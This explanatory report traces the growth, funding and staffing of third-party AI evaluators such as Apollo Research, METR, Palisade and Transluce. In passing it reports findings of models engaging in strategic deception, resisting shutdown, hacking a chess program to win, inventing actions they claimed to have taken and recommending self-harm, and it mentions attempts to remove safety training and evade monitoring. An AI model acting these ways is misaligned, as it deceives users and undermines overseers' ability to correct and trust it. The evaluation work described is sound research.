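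This case shows the weakness in the argument for repeated attempts. The developer had a detector, tried a fix and got a much better score, but still could not be sure what the fix had done. Apollo could see as much as it did only because OpenAI gave it limited access to the models' private reasoning, which outsiders normally don't get. The project also shows how hard it can be to separate evaluation from alignment research, since Apollo's staff were both measuring a model's behaviour and helping to develop a method for changing it.

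By July 2026 Apollo's list of tests had 16 entries, 12 for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic models and one for a Meta model. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any frontier model it had previously studied, and that GPT-5.6 Sol posed no substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo is willing to report bad results and to withhold a verdict, but most of its published tests are of OpenAI models, so losing OpenAI's cooperation would seriously harm it.

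### What happened to the interpretability team

Apollo's interpretability researchers started with the problem of superposition, in which a neural network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron rarely has one clear meaning. Sparse dictionary learning untangles these concepts by training a second, simpler network to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of many candidate concepts, with only a few active at a time. Sharkey had worked on this at Conjecture, and at Apollo he supervised trainees who published on it. The team also developed an improved training method that aimed to pick out the concepts that matter to the network's output.

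In its larger project, the team spent about nine months trying to invent both a new theory of how to interpret networks and a technique based on it, called the Local Interaction Basis. Apollo described the empirical results as mostly negative and thought it had tried the technique on large models before it was sure it worked on toy ones. The team had also kept its interpretability work private for its first six months because it feared helping others build more capable AI. Apollo later found that the lack of outside criticism had been a bigger drawback than it expected, though it wasn't sure the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

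By December 2024 the team had a new approach, parameter decomposition. Dictionary learning describes a network's activity but doesn't immediately show how the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, produce that activity. Parameter decomposition tries to split the parameters into the smallest set of simple parts that together do what the network does. Early results on toy models were encouraging. In a separate project, the team tested whether simple detectors that read a model's internal activity could catch it lying. Apollo tentatively concluded that the detectors could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough alone.

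At that point Apollo hoped to expand the team. It thought most interpretability research followed the interests of the big AI companies, and that the field needed an organisation outside those companies to improve and attack its methods. Apollo wanted to be that organisation and was looking for a large donor. A philanthropist had already commissioned it to propose a programme to support the field, and as part of that work Sharkey led a review of the field's unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) lists six authors at Apollo.

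Sharkey has since left Apollo. His LessWrong profile now reads "Goodfire (London). Formerly cofounded Apollo Research." *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a MATS page for applicants to its research training programme, lists Sharkey as a principal investigator at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. It lists Bushnaq, another of Apollo's starting members, as a member of Goodfire's technical staff. Sharkey writes on the page that his team developed parameter decomposition at Apollo and then at Goodfire.

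Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Apollo Research's *Our blog* has no post announcing that the interpretability team had closed, so it is unclear whether Apollo gave up the work because it couldn't find the donor it wanted, because its leaders preferred to focus on scheming, or because the researchers got a better offer. The researchers continued to do safety research, and the independent centre that Apollo wanted to build ended up, at least in part, inside a company.

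### The change to a company

Apollo had considered becoming a company from the start. In 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that the decision would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and on whether Apollo had a product that made AI safer and that people would pay for. He suggested selling audits, interpretability tools, or attacks on clients' models to find weaknesses. But he warned that maximising profit from such services would create "obvious perverse incentives", and said that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything.

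By December 2024 Apollo had money from many donors but was still looking for funders who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. It had also obtained US nonprofit status for a new entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, and expected to leave its fiscal sponsor early in 2025. Hobbhahn had originally hoped it would leave within 6 to 12 months of the launch.

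On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It thought safety tools were far behind where they needed to be, and that a company could grow faster. It also expected safety for advanced AI to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. The announcement did not mention a shortage of donations, but Apollo's complaints about fundraising a year earlier suggest that this played a part.

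The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, a company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others also invested. Apollo did not announce the amount but said investors had offered more than it was seeking. Donors still pay for some of its research and help fund its governance work.

The company also bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside firm that Apollo hired to value it. Donors had paid for the nonprofit's software and research methods to serve a charitable purpose, so giving them to a business with private shareholders would have been hard to justify. Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future, but it aimed to spend the remaining funds on the same mission, for example by supporting evaluation research elsewhere.

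To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was already one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024. The board had three seats in January 2026, so he held a third of the votes, and mission directors will hold the same share if it grows to six. That gives them influence but not control, unless Apollo adds other powers. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

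These arrangements only partly address the worry from 2023. They make it harder for investors to force Apollo to drop its mission, but a subtler danger is a conflict of interest in its testing. Apollo offers its product first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, so it could end up selling to a developer whose models it also tests. Because it sells protection against misbehaving AI, it also has a reason to make such misbehaviour sound common. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, two months before the change. However, it already depended on developers for access as a nonprofit, and income from ordinary businesses might make it easier to publish something a developer dislikes.

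### Monitoring software and work inside OpenAI

The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. Watcher Live watches an agent as it works and can block an action or redirect the agent, while Watcher Analyze helps engineers study past failures. The monitoring team looks for scheming and for problems that already occur, such as agents leaking passwords or going beyond their instructions. Its researchers are supposed to learn from what goes wrong in customers' systems and publish their findings, so the business may produce evidence that laboratory tests could not.

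The research team also changed direction. By May 2026, testing current models was its second priority, because Apollo thought such tests could not show what the next generation would do. Its first priority was the "science of scheming", which covers questions that alignment researchers also study: whether longer and more demanding training will tend to give future models goals their developers don't want, and whether training against those goals will fail.

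Like Barnes, Apollo had come to think that testing a finished model just before release was not enough. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published that September, it argued that evaluators needed to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Several AI companies had just promised something close to this, but Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or their findings had little influence.

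In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

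The access is narrower than Apollo had called for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme did not meet Altman's commitment.

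Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

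## Which other groups took up outside evaluation?

At least five other nonprofits began testing frontier models. Palisade Research and Transluce, like Apollo, were new organisations. FAR.AI was already an alignment nonprofit and added evaluations to its work. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a large policy institute, hired people who could work with AI models. Another nonprofit, AVERI, launched in January 2026 to work out how outside audits should be done.

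| Group | Started | Leaders' earlier work | Legal form | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | 2023 | Jeffrey Ladish: information security at Anthropic | US charity | Hacking, deception, resistance to shutdown | 18 people listed |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt: Berkeley professor, earlier at OpenAI. Sarah Schwettmann: MIT research scientist | Nonprofit | Rare and unexpected behaviour; also builds tools for other testers | About 20 |
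| FAR.AI | 2022, for alignment research | Four alignment researchers, three of them still doctoral students | Sponsored project at first, now a nonprofit | Models before release; publishes safety rankings | 43 staff in July 2026, 20 of them technical |
| SecureBio's AI team | AI work by 2024 | Biosecurity researchers | Team in a nonprofit | Help with dangerous biology | Tripled in 2025 |
| RAND's evaluation team | 2023 | Jeff Alstott: White House and US intelligence. Sella Nevo: Google | Team in a nonprofit institute | Mainly biological risk | One team in a large institute |
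| AVERI | 2025 | Miles Brundage: policy research at OpenAI | US charity | Audit standards and a few pilot audits | 7 in January 2026 |

### New organisations: Palisade and Transluce

Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security programme before starting Palisade. Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile drawn from tax data, dates the organisation's founding to 2023. When Palisade advertised its first two research engineering jobs, it consisted of Ladish, a chief of staff and a part-time treasurer. Palisade Research's *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers* offered $150,000 to $250,000 a year to people who were very good at either software engineering or working with language models. Hacking experience was a bonus, and the listed qualifications didn't include a background in alignment.

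Palisade Research's small team could start work because it didn't need a developer's permission. Its first well-known project, BadLlama, spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a Llama 2 model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. Palisade made demonstrations like this mainly for policymakers, and BadLlama was cited in Senate hearings and forums. In 2025 Palisade reported that some AI agents resisted being shut down even when told not to, and that some cheated at chess by hacking the program they were playing in. Such demonstrations are good at convincing legislators that something can happen, but they are less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, because they usually come after the release and provide little evidence of how often the behaviour would occur.

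Palisade Research, which now lists 18 people, has hired from the existing safety groups and also taken on people those groups would probably never have employed. Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, a senior researcher, had worked at Redwood Research and MIRI, and Jeremy Schlatter, a research engineer, had worked at MIRI and OpenAI. The head of research, Dmitrii Volkov, had worked for the antivirus company Kaspersky and left a doctorate in cybersecurity to join. Others came from management consulting and a YouTube science channel.

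Transluce began with more senior people. Steinhardt, its chief executive, is a professor at Berkeley and, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a former research scientist at OpenAI. Schwettmann, its chief scientist, studied the internal workings of neural networks at MIT, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. Both still used their university titles when the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers, listed them as speakers at its launch. Universities therefore lost only part of their time, much as ARC's theory team lost part of Christiano's.

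In its founding letter, Transluce argued that companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety because they have a commercial interest in the result. It planned to build testing tools in the open, try them first on models that anyone can download, and approach the big developers once outsiders had checked the tools. One LessWrong reader objected that developers will learn to beat any test they are given, but added that a tester who runs the test for them at least knows how many times they tried.

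This is a problem for a group that publishes its methods, but Transluce's approach reduces it because much of its work uses AI to search for misbehaviour instead of scoring a fixed list of questions. It trains one model to find realistic prompts that make another model do something rare and unwanted. Transluce reports in an appeal to donors, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, that this method found models that sometimes recommended self-harm to users. When it tested OpenAI's o3 before release, it found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken on the user's behalf.

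Transluce also makes software for other evaluators. More than 25 organisations, including METR, Apollo, Palisade and Redwood as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used Docent, its tool for analysing long records of AI agents' actions. Jobs building such tools resemble jobs at a software company. Transluce earned about 20% of its funding from this work.

Built In's *Transluce*, a listing on a technology jobs site, says the group has 20 employees. One Transluce advertisement offered $250,000 to $500,000 a year to researchers who understood mental health or child safety and could adapt technical tests. Few alignment researchers would fit that description. But Transluce's appeal to donors mentions staff from Google DeepMind and says the group regularly outcompetes top AI companies for the people it wants to hire. Neil Chowdhury, a member of the founding team, had worked on safety at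 OpenAI, according to MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*.

Neither Palisade nor Transluce existed before 2023, so all their jobs were new, but the field didn't necessarily gain one person per job. When Chowdhury joined Transluce, OpenAI had one fewer safety researcher unless it hired a replacement. The effect on the field depends on who filled the jobs that new hires left, which staff pages don't show.

### An alignment nonprofit that added evaluations: FAR.AI

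FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research in 2022. Its founders, Adam Gleave, Ethan Perez, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, were alignment researchers who had just finished their doctorates or were still working on them. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but couldn't easily hire them, and that many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a way in. The fund would hire and train engineers and lend them to researchers free of charge.

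At first FAR.AI could offer only contracts. It was a sponsored project of a charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, and could not hire employees directly under that arrangement, according to a 2022 job advertisement, *Operations Manager*. Research engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour on contracts of 6 to 12 months, which was about the same as Barnes was paying her contractors at the time, or somewhat more. FAR.AI has since raised over $30 million, which it says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* will help it offer competitive long-term positions.

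Some of FAR.AI's early work was already close to evaluation. One of the three topics it hired engineers for in 2022 was searching for weaknesses in systems that are better than humans at one thing, such as the Go-playing program KataGo. Searching for weaknesses in a company's chatbot requires similar skills. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the group now says it tests models for developers before release and publishes safety rankings. It presents this testing as a way to get its own research adopted.

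*Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists 43 staff, of whom 20 are technical and eight run events and programmes. Not all of them are evaluators, and the list doesn't show how many of the 20 mainly test models. An engineer who switches from developing a robustness method to testing other people's models has moved from alignment research to evaluation without changing employer. Nobody outside would notice, but the loss to alignment research is the same as if the engineer had gone to METR. Counting only moves between employers could therefore understate how much evaluation drew from alignment.

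Other groups took up outside evaluation on a smaller scale. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, helped produce SecureBio's best-known test. In October 2026, a Redwood researcher joined METR's attempt to get past OpenAI's monitoring, although Redwood remains mainly an alignment group.

### Institutes that hired AI staff: SecureBio and RAND

SecureBio's main concern is pandemics, including deliberate ones. It became interested in language models because they might help people without the necessary skills make a dangerous virus. Its *AI and Biotechnology Risks* shows that this work was under way by 2024.

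Its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix complicated laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. This made it hard to argue that models knew too little virology to be dangerous. However, answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, acknowledge that nobody yet knows how such scores translate into real-world risk.

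SecureBio then built tests in which AI agents had to carry out parts of the work, such as using specialised software to redesign viral proteins. The agents could use the software but applied their knowledge inconsistently over long sequences of steps. All of this work required virologists to write the questions, machine learning researchers to get the best out of the models, and software engineers to run the tests. Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, report that the AI team tripled in 2025. Some of its staff also work directly on reducing risk. They gave AI companies lists of dangerous topics so that the companies could remove the material from their training data, and the lists influenced the design of several frontier models.

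RAND has advised the US government on security since the 1940s. Alstott, who had worked at the White House and managed programmes in the intelligence community, founded its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology now carries on that work and also runs Canary, a joint project with METR. The center's director, Nevo, previously led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo recalls that models "couldn't really do much" when RAND began evaluating them three years earlier. They can now use remotely operated laboratories to design and make potentially worrying products without human help, and they are getting closer to being able to make pathogens.

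In 2025 RAND was hiring for a team called AI Capability Evaluations. In its posting for an *AI Evaluations Research Scientist*, RAND required a doctorate, or a lower degree and three to five years' experience, as well as the ability to program in Python and a strong interest in national security risks from AI. The pay was $115,400 to $246,600. The jobs lasted one year and could be renewed for up to three, because RAND wanted to create a sense of urgency. A researcher with a permanent post at an AI company would give up money and security to take one, but it could suit a recent graduate or someone who wanted to move into government.

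These institutes existed long before they needed evaluators, so their presence on a list of employers doesn't mean much by itself. But the jobs were new, and many went to people with different training from alignment researchers. A virologist who writes test questions for SecureBio would probably otherwise be doing virology. The engineers are harder to classify, because RAND also advertised a junior version of its evaluation job, *AI Evaluations Research Associate*, on the effective altruism movement's website. Some of its applicants would have been considering METR and Redwood too.

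### Standards for testers: AVERI

Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, advising it on how to prepare for human-level AI, and left in October 2024. He then co-founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of the most capable AI systems effective and universal. AVERI plans a few pilot audits but doesn't intend to become an auditor, so it isn't a third-party evaluation nonprofit as defined here.

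By the time AVERI launched, there were enough outside testers to have a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce helped set up, had produced AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside tests that covers access to the model, independence and openness about methods. Brundage calls it a bronze standard and wants a gold one. AVERI and outside researchers published a framework with four levels of assurance, from limited testing to assurance strong enough to support an international treaty. Kahn (2026) explains in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the lowest level resembles the outside testing that AI companies already arrange.

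Moving up the levels requires people who understand both AI and auditing. Such people are rare and, Kahn notes, often take lucrative jobs at the companies they would otherwise audit. Brundage proposes forming teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, universities and the AI safety nonprofits. If this works, auditing will create many jobs for people outside AI safety, but the auditing teams will also compete with the nonprofits for staff.

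Governments have started paying for tests too. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it was part of a group led by FAR.AI that had won a contract from the European Commission's AI Office. The group will track whether AI makes it easier to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SecureBio will work on the biological part for three years.

### Testers that started as companies

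Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), Gray Swan and Haize Labs are companies that test AI systems for weaknesses. This work suits a company because it has natural customers. A bank about to put a chatbot on its website, or a developer about to release a model, has good reason to pay someone to try to break it first. In 2023, hardly anybody would have paid Apollo to find out whether future models might scheme against their developers, so it needed donors for that research. It became a company only when it had monitoring software to sell.

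A company can raise money from investors and give its staff shares, which might eventually be worth much more than their salaries. A nonprofit can pay high salaries if its donors agree, as Transluce's advertisement shows, but it has no shares to give. Since most AI companies offer shares, somebody who wants to get rich will usually do better there than at a nonprofit tester.

The disadvantage is that the client is often the company whose model is being tested. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, also tests models. Its *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen the company as an outside evaluator, and argued that this would save the government from building costly testing facilities. In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale. Scale's tests of models from Meta and its rivals may still be fair, but they are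 now harder to call independent.

SecureBio is a nonprofit, but it still judges its customers' products, because it licenses its tests to several AI companies and sometimes charges developers for the cost of assessing a model. It manages this conflict of interest with published rules. It never accepts money that depends on the result, and it discloses any payment. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not a bad score. It also keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's results on the private questions with those on the others, to check whether the developer might have trained on the test.

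A company could adopt the same rules, and Brundage expects companies to do most of the auditing eventually. Financial auditors are also companies, and the businesses they inspect pay their fees. In the United States, a separate nonprofit board has overseen these auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage wants similar oversight for AI, partly because he worries that auditors competing for business would produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit.

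## How fast did they grow, and how much of the field did they employ?

By September 2025 METR and Apollo had about 50 staff between them, up from about six at the end of 2022. That was roughly one in twelve of the people doing technical AI safety work, and the two organizations accounted for about one in seven of the jobs the field had added in three years. Both fractions depend on a rough count of the field, and reasonable changes to that count can halve or nearly double them.

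### Counting the staff

Anyone who wants yearly figures has to piece them together from tax returns, job advertisements, Apollo's own reports and outside estimates. On its tax return, Form 990, a nonprofit gives the number of people it employed at any time in the year, including interns and people who left but not contractors.

Intellispect, a website that summarises these returns, lists eight employees for the whole of ARC in 2022. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists 28 for 2023, the year before METR had its own payroll.

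METR described a team of about 20 in its job advertisement for a *Head of Operations* and about 25 in one for an *Operations Lead*, which was online by April 2025. The first advertisement had a late-August deadline and listed the chief executive and the head of research as separate posts, which dates it to the summer of 2024.

McAleese, who counted the people working in the field in 2022, did so again in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which gives full-time equivalents (FTEs) for both groups. The latest total for METR comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article about Barnes.

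| Date | Group | Headcount | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All of ARC | 8 employees | Tax return, from Intellispect |
| May 2023 | Apollo | 8 starting members, one of whom soon left | Launch announcement |
| 2023 | All of ARC | 28 employees | Tax return, from Cause IQ |
| About September 2023 | Apollo | 7 FTEs | Own report |
| May 2024 | Apollo | 15 FTEs | Own report |
| Summer 2024 | METR | About 20 | Job advertisement |
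| December 2024 | Apollo | 5 more full-time hires, so at most 20 | Own report |
| By April 2025 | METR | About 25 | Job advertisement |
| September 2025 | METR | 31 FTEs | Estimate by McAleese |
| September 2025 | Apollo | 19 FTEs | Estimate by McAleese |
| Summer 2026 | METR | 35 | Press report, from 金融界 |

The two figures for ARC combine theorists with evaluators. In its 2022 return, ARC said it had hired six people to do machine learning research, software engineering and data generation for the evaluations project. It had also hired three summer interns for theory, and Mark Xu was already on the payroll. That makes ten people, more than the eight employees on the return, so at least two must have been contractors or paid in some other way. Barnes had started with contractors, and ARC spent $286,244 on outside services that year. Six is still the best figure for her team at the end of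 2022, provided nobody had left by then.

In 2023 the theory side hired two more staff and hosted five visiting researchers, while Christiano drew no salary. The theorists accounted for about eight of the 28 employees if the visitors were on the payroll, and about three if they weren't. That leaves 20 to 25 people for evaluations and administration over the year, some of whom may have stayed only briefly. So Barnes's team probably tripled or quadrupled that year.

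METR then seems to have stopped growing for several months, since it still had only about 20 people in the summer of 2024. Its first tax return as a separate organisation somewhat supports this figure. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, and the 11 paid people named on the return received about half of that pay. One would expect that share with a staff of twenty-odd.

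### Why they did not grow faster

Apollo doubled in about eight months. If nobody left after May 2024, it had 20 staff in December 2024, but McAleese estimated 19 for September 2025. Either Apollo hardly grew in 2025 or it was replacing people as they left. The interpretability researchers' move to Goodfire may partly explain the apparent lack of growth, and McAleese may also have missed someone.

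The two groups together had about 35 people by the summer of 2024 and 50 a little over a year later. They therefore added about two-thirds of their post-2022 jobs in the first 20 months.

In its first-year review, Apollo Research reported losing people to industry because it couldn't make offers quickly or with enough certainty, and couldn't match the salaries they expected. Hiring had improved by December 2024. All five new hires had been its first choices, and applicants were more senior than before. It still wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries", which suggests that some strong candidates never applied or were hard to keep. In 2026, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the new company opened an office in San Francisco, where many of its competitors for staff are.

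By 2026, METR had the opposite complaint. Barnes told Business Insider that she could raise the money to make the team many times larger but couldn't find the people, even though METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Money does seem to have been plentiful, as AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's team grew only from 31 to 35 in most of a year despite that funding, so it probably is short of suitable applicants. However, much of the money arrived too recently to have turned into staff, and the shortage depends partly on METR's hiring standards.

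METR has probably grown a little since that summer. It now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, plus its leaders and policy staff, so around seven in ten of its people are technical.

### How big was the field?

McAleese estimated that in 2022 the field had about 300 technical FTEs and about 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Nobody has published a comparable count by another method, so most statements about the field's growth are based on these figures.

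For the 2025 estimate, McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each one's staff from much the same public sources as in 2022. The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. Three of them had closed, leaving 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations.

As in 2022, this method works better for small nonprofits than for universities and companies. A researcher at CHAI told McAleese that the list should show about 18 FTEs for CHAI instead of 10. The same researcher argued that the list counts people at AI safety organisations, and so misses academics who do similar work under another label. It also misses many Chinese research groups. McAleese agreed with the point about academics and added that someone who divides their time between safety and other research would not appear.

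The company figures are probably too low as well. The list has 30 people at Google DeepMind, while one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. The list has 15 at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 20 in 2022.

The count is also too high in places, because not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS, which trains researchers. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and someone who works there guessed that a quarter of them dealt with the governance of very advanced AI.

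McAleese included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the 300 people the field seems to have gained may already have been working in it. The 2025 list allows a rough check. Organisations that started in 2023 or later had 243 of the 604 FTEs. The older ones had 361, and the three that later closed had 25 more. If every older organisation was already as big in 2022 as it is on the 2025 list, the field had 386 people then and has gained only about 220 since.

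In reality many of these groups were smaller in 2022, so the gain was probably more than 220. McAleese's published growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, have the same weakness because they come from curves that count each organisation at its present size from the year it started. This method puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which can't be right. The curves therefore make the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

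### The evaluators' share

The simplest version of the sum uses McAleese's own numbers:

1. METR had 31 FTEs and Apollo had 19, which makes 50.
2. Dividing 50 by a field of 600 gives 8.3%, or one person in twelve.
3. At the end of 2022 Barnes's team had about six people and Apollo did not exist, so the two groups had grown by 44.
4. Dividing 44 by the field's growth of 300 gives 14.7%, or about one new job in seven.

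The second share is larger because both groups were new, so most of their staff count as growth, unlike Google DeepMind's safety team, which consisted mostly of existing staff.

The figure of 50 is probably too high for technical staff. METR had a total staff of only about 25 in the spring of 2025, so McAleese's count of 31 a few months later almost certainly includes its operations and policy staff. His count of 19 for Apollo probably also includes its governance team. If seven in ten of the 50 were technical, as at METR now, the two groups had about 35 technical staff. ARC hired all six of its 2022 evaluators for technical work, so the number of technical staff would have grown by about 29.

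Including the smaller groups raises the estimate. McAleese counts 15 people at Transluce and 6 at Palisade. FAR.AI has 15, but many of them did alignment research and the group already existed in 2022, so counting all 15 as new evaluators gives an upper bound.

The field may also be much bigger than 600. One reader noticed that McAleese kept raising the estimates for past years, and calculated that the true 2025 figure could be 50 to 100% higher if the pattern continued. The last two rows of the table increase the size of the field in both years by those proportions.

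| Assumption | Evaluators, 2025 | Field, 2025 | Share of staff | Evaluators' growth | Field's growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Apollo, McAleese's figures | 50 | 600 | 8% | 44 | 300 | 15% |
| Their technical staff only | 35 | 600 | 6% | 29 | 300 | 10% |
| Transluce and Palisade added | 71 | 600 | 12% | 65 | 300 | 22% |
| FAR.AI added as well | 86 | 600 | 14% | Up to 80 | 300 | Up to 27% |
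| METR and Apollo, growth from the 2025 list alone | 50 | 600 | 8% | 44 | 220 | 20% |
| METR and Apollo, field half as large again | 50 | 900 | 6% | 44 | 450 | 10% |
| METR and Apollo, field twice as large | 50 | 1,200 | 4% | 44 | 600 | 7% |

Under both assumptions that lower the share, counting only technical staff and doubling the size of the field, METR and Apollo account for 3% of the field's staff and 5% of its growth.

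The figures for the smaller groups are less reliable than those for METR and Apollo. Siviq, another site that summarises tax returns, shows that Palisade had 18 people in Europe alone, three times McAleese's figure for the whole group. But Palisade spent only $336,070 there, or less than $19,000 a person, so few of them can have worked full-time for a full year. Even if all 18 had, the share of staff including Transluce and Palisade would rise only from 12% to about 14%. SecureBio and RAND are missing from McAleese's technical list, so their evaluators would have to be added to both the nonprofit count and the total. If the two had 20 evaluators between them, the share for all the nonprofits, including FAR.AI, would be about 17%.

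METR and Apollo together probably employed less than 8% of the field, because the list probably misses more people elsewhere than at these two groups. But most of the people missing from the list are academics who don't call their work AI safety, and few of them would have been choosing between METR and an alignment team. Among people who might have made that choice, the two groups' share is probably closer to 8% than to 4%.

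Net growth also undercounts hiring when people leave. An organisation that hires ten people and loses five grows by five, but it has taken ten people from elsewhere. METR and Apollo must therefore have hired at least 44 people in these three years, and probably hired more.

### Compared with Anthropic and the UK institute

McAleese gave Anthropic 40 technical safety staff in 2025, nine more than METR. The 2022 figure was 15, so on these counts Anthropic added 25 people while METR and Apollo together added 44. This comparison is too favorable to the evaluators. The other 2022 headcount gave Anthropic about 35, and McAleese has conceded that the 2025 figures for the big developers could be too low. It is safer to say that METR, which consisted of Barnes and a few contractors in 2022, had grown to roughly the same order of size as a leading company's safety teams.

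The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that started in 2023, had 50 technical staff on the same list, as many as METR and Apollo combined. These three were the only organisations McAleese classed as doing mainly evaluations, and together they had a sixth of the field's technical staff. Any concern that testing models drew people away from alignment research therefore applies at least as much to the British government as to the two nonprofits.

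## Who paid for them?

Donors who already supported AI safety research paid for the first third-party evaluators. METR later attracted funding from larger charities with broader interests, and it refuses money from AI companies. Apollo charges AI companies for its work, and in January 2026 it also took money from investors. Both groups need access to the companies' models, so neither is fully independent.

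### ARC before the split

Because Barnes's team began inside ARC, its early finances are part of ARC's. ARC spent $153,352 in 2021, according to tax data on Grantable, a website for people seeking grants. It spent about $1.4 million in 2022, when Barnes was hiring her first staff, and $6.3 million in 2023, when her team tripled or quadrupled.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in 2022 and then another $1.25 million. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cause IQ lists $1.25 million from Good Ventures to ARC, which is probably the same money listed under the foundation that paid it.

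The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave ARC $1.25 million. FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars, and ARC returned the grant. The grant was almost as much as ARC spent that year, but ARC still grew, taking in $10 million in 2023.

The largest grant that Cause IQ names is $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. The grant was for general support of the ARC Evals team. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects, gave $1.5 million to ARC as a whole, and Good Ventures made a grant for research related to AI alignment. If all three grants arrived in 2023, they made up 46% of ARC's income that year.

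Only one of these donors chose to fund evaluations in particular. Money that the others gave with alignment research in mind could have ended up paying for tests, but this doesn't seem to have left the theorists short, since ARC took in $3.8 million more than it spent in 2023.

### What METR took with it

When the two teams separated, ARC paid METR $4,553,935 and recorded the payment as a "program spin-off". Kindora, another website for grant seekers, dates the payment to 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Kindora's 2025 totals for ARC ($5.2 million in income, $9.1 million in spending and $3.7 million in assets) match Grantable's totals for 2024.

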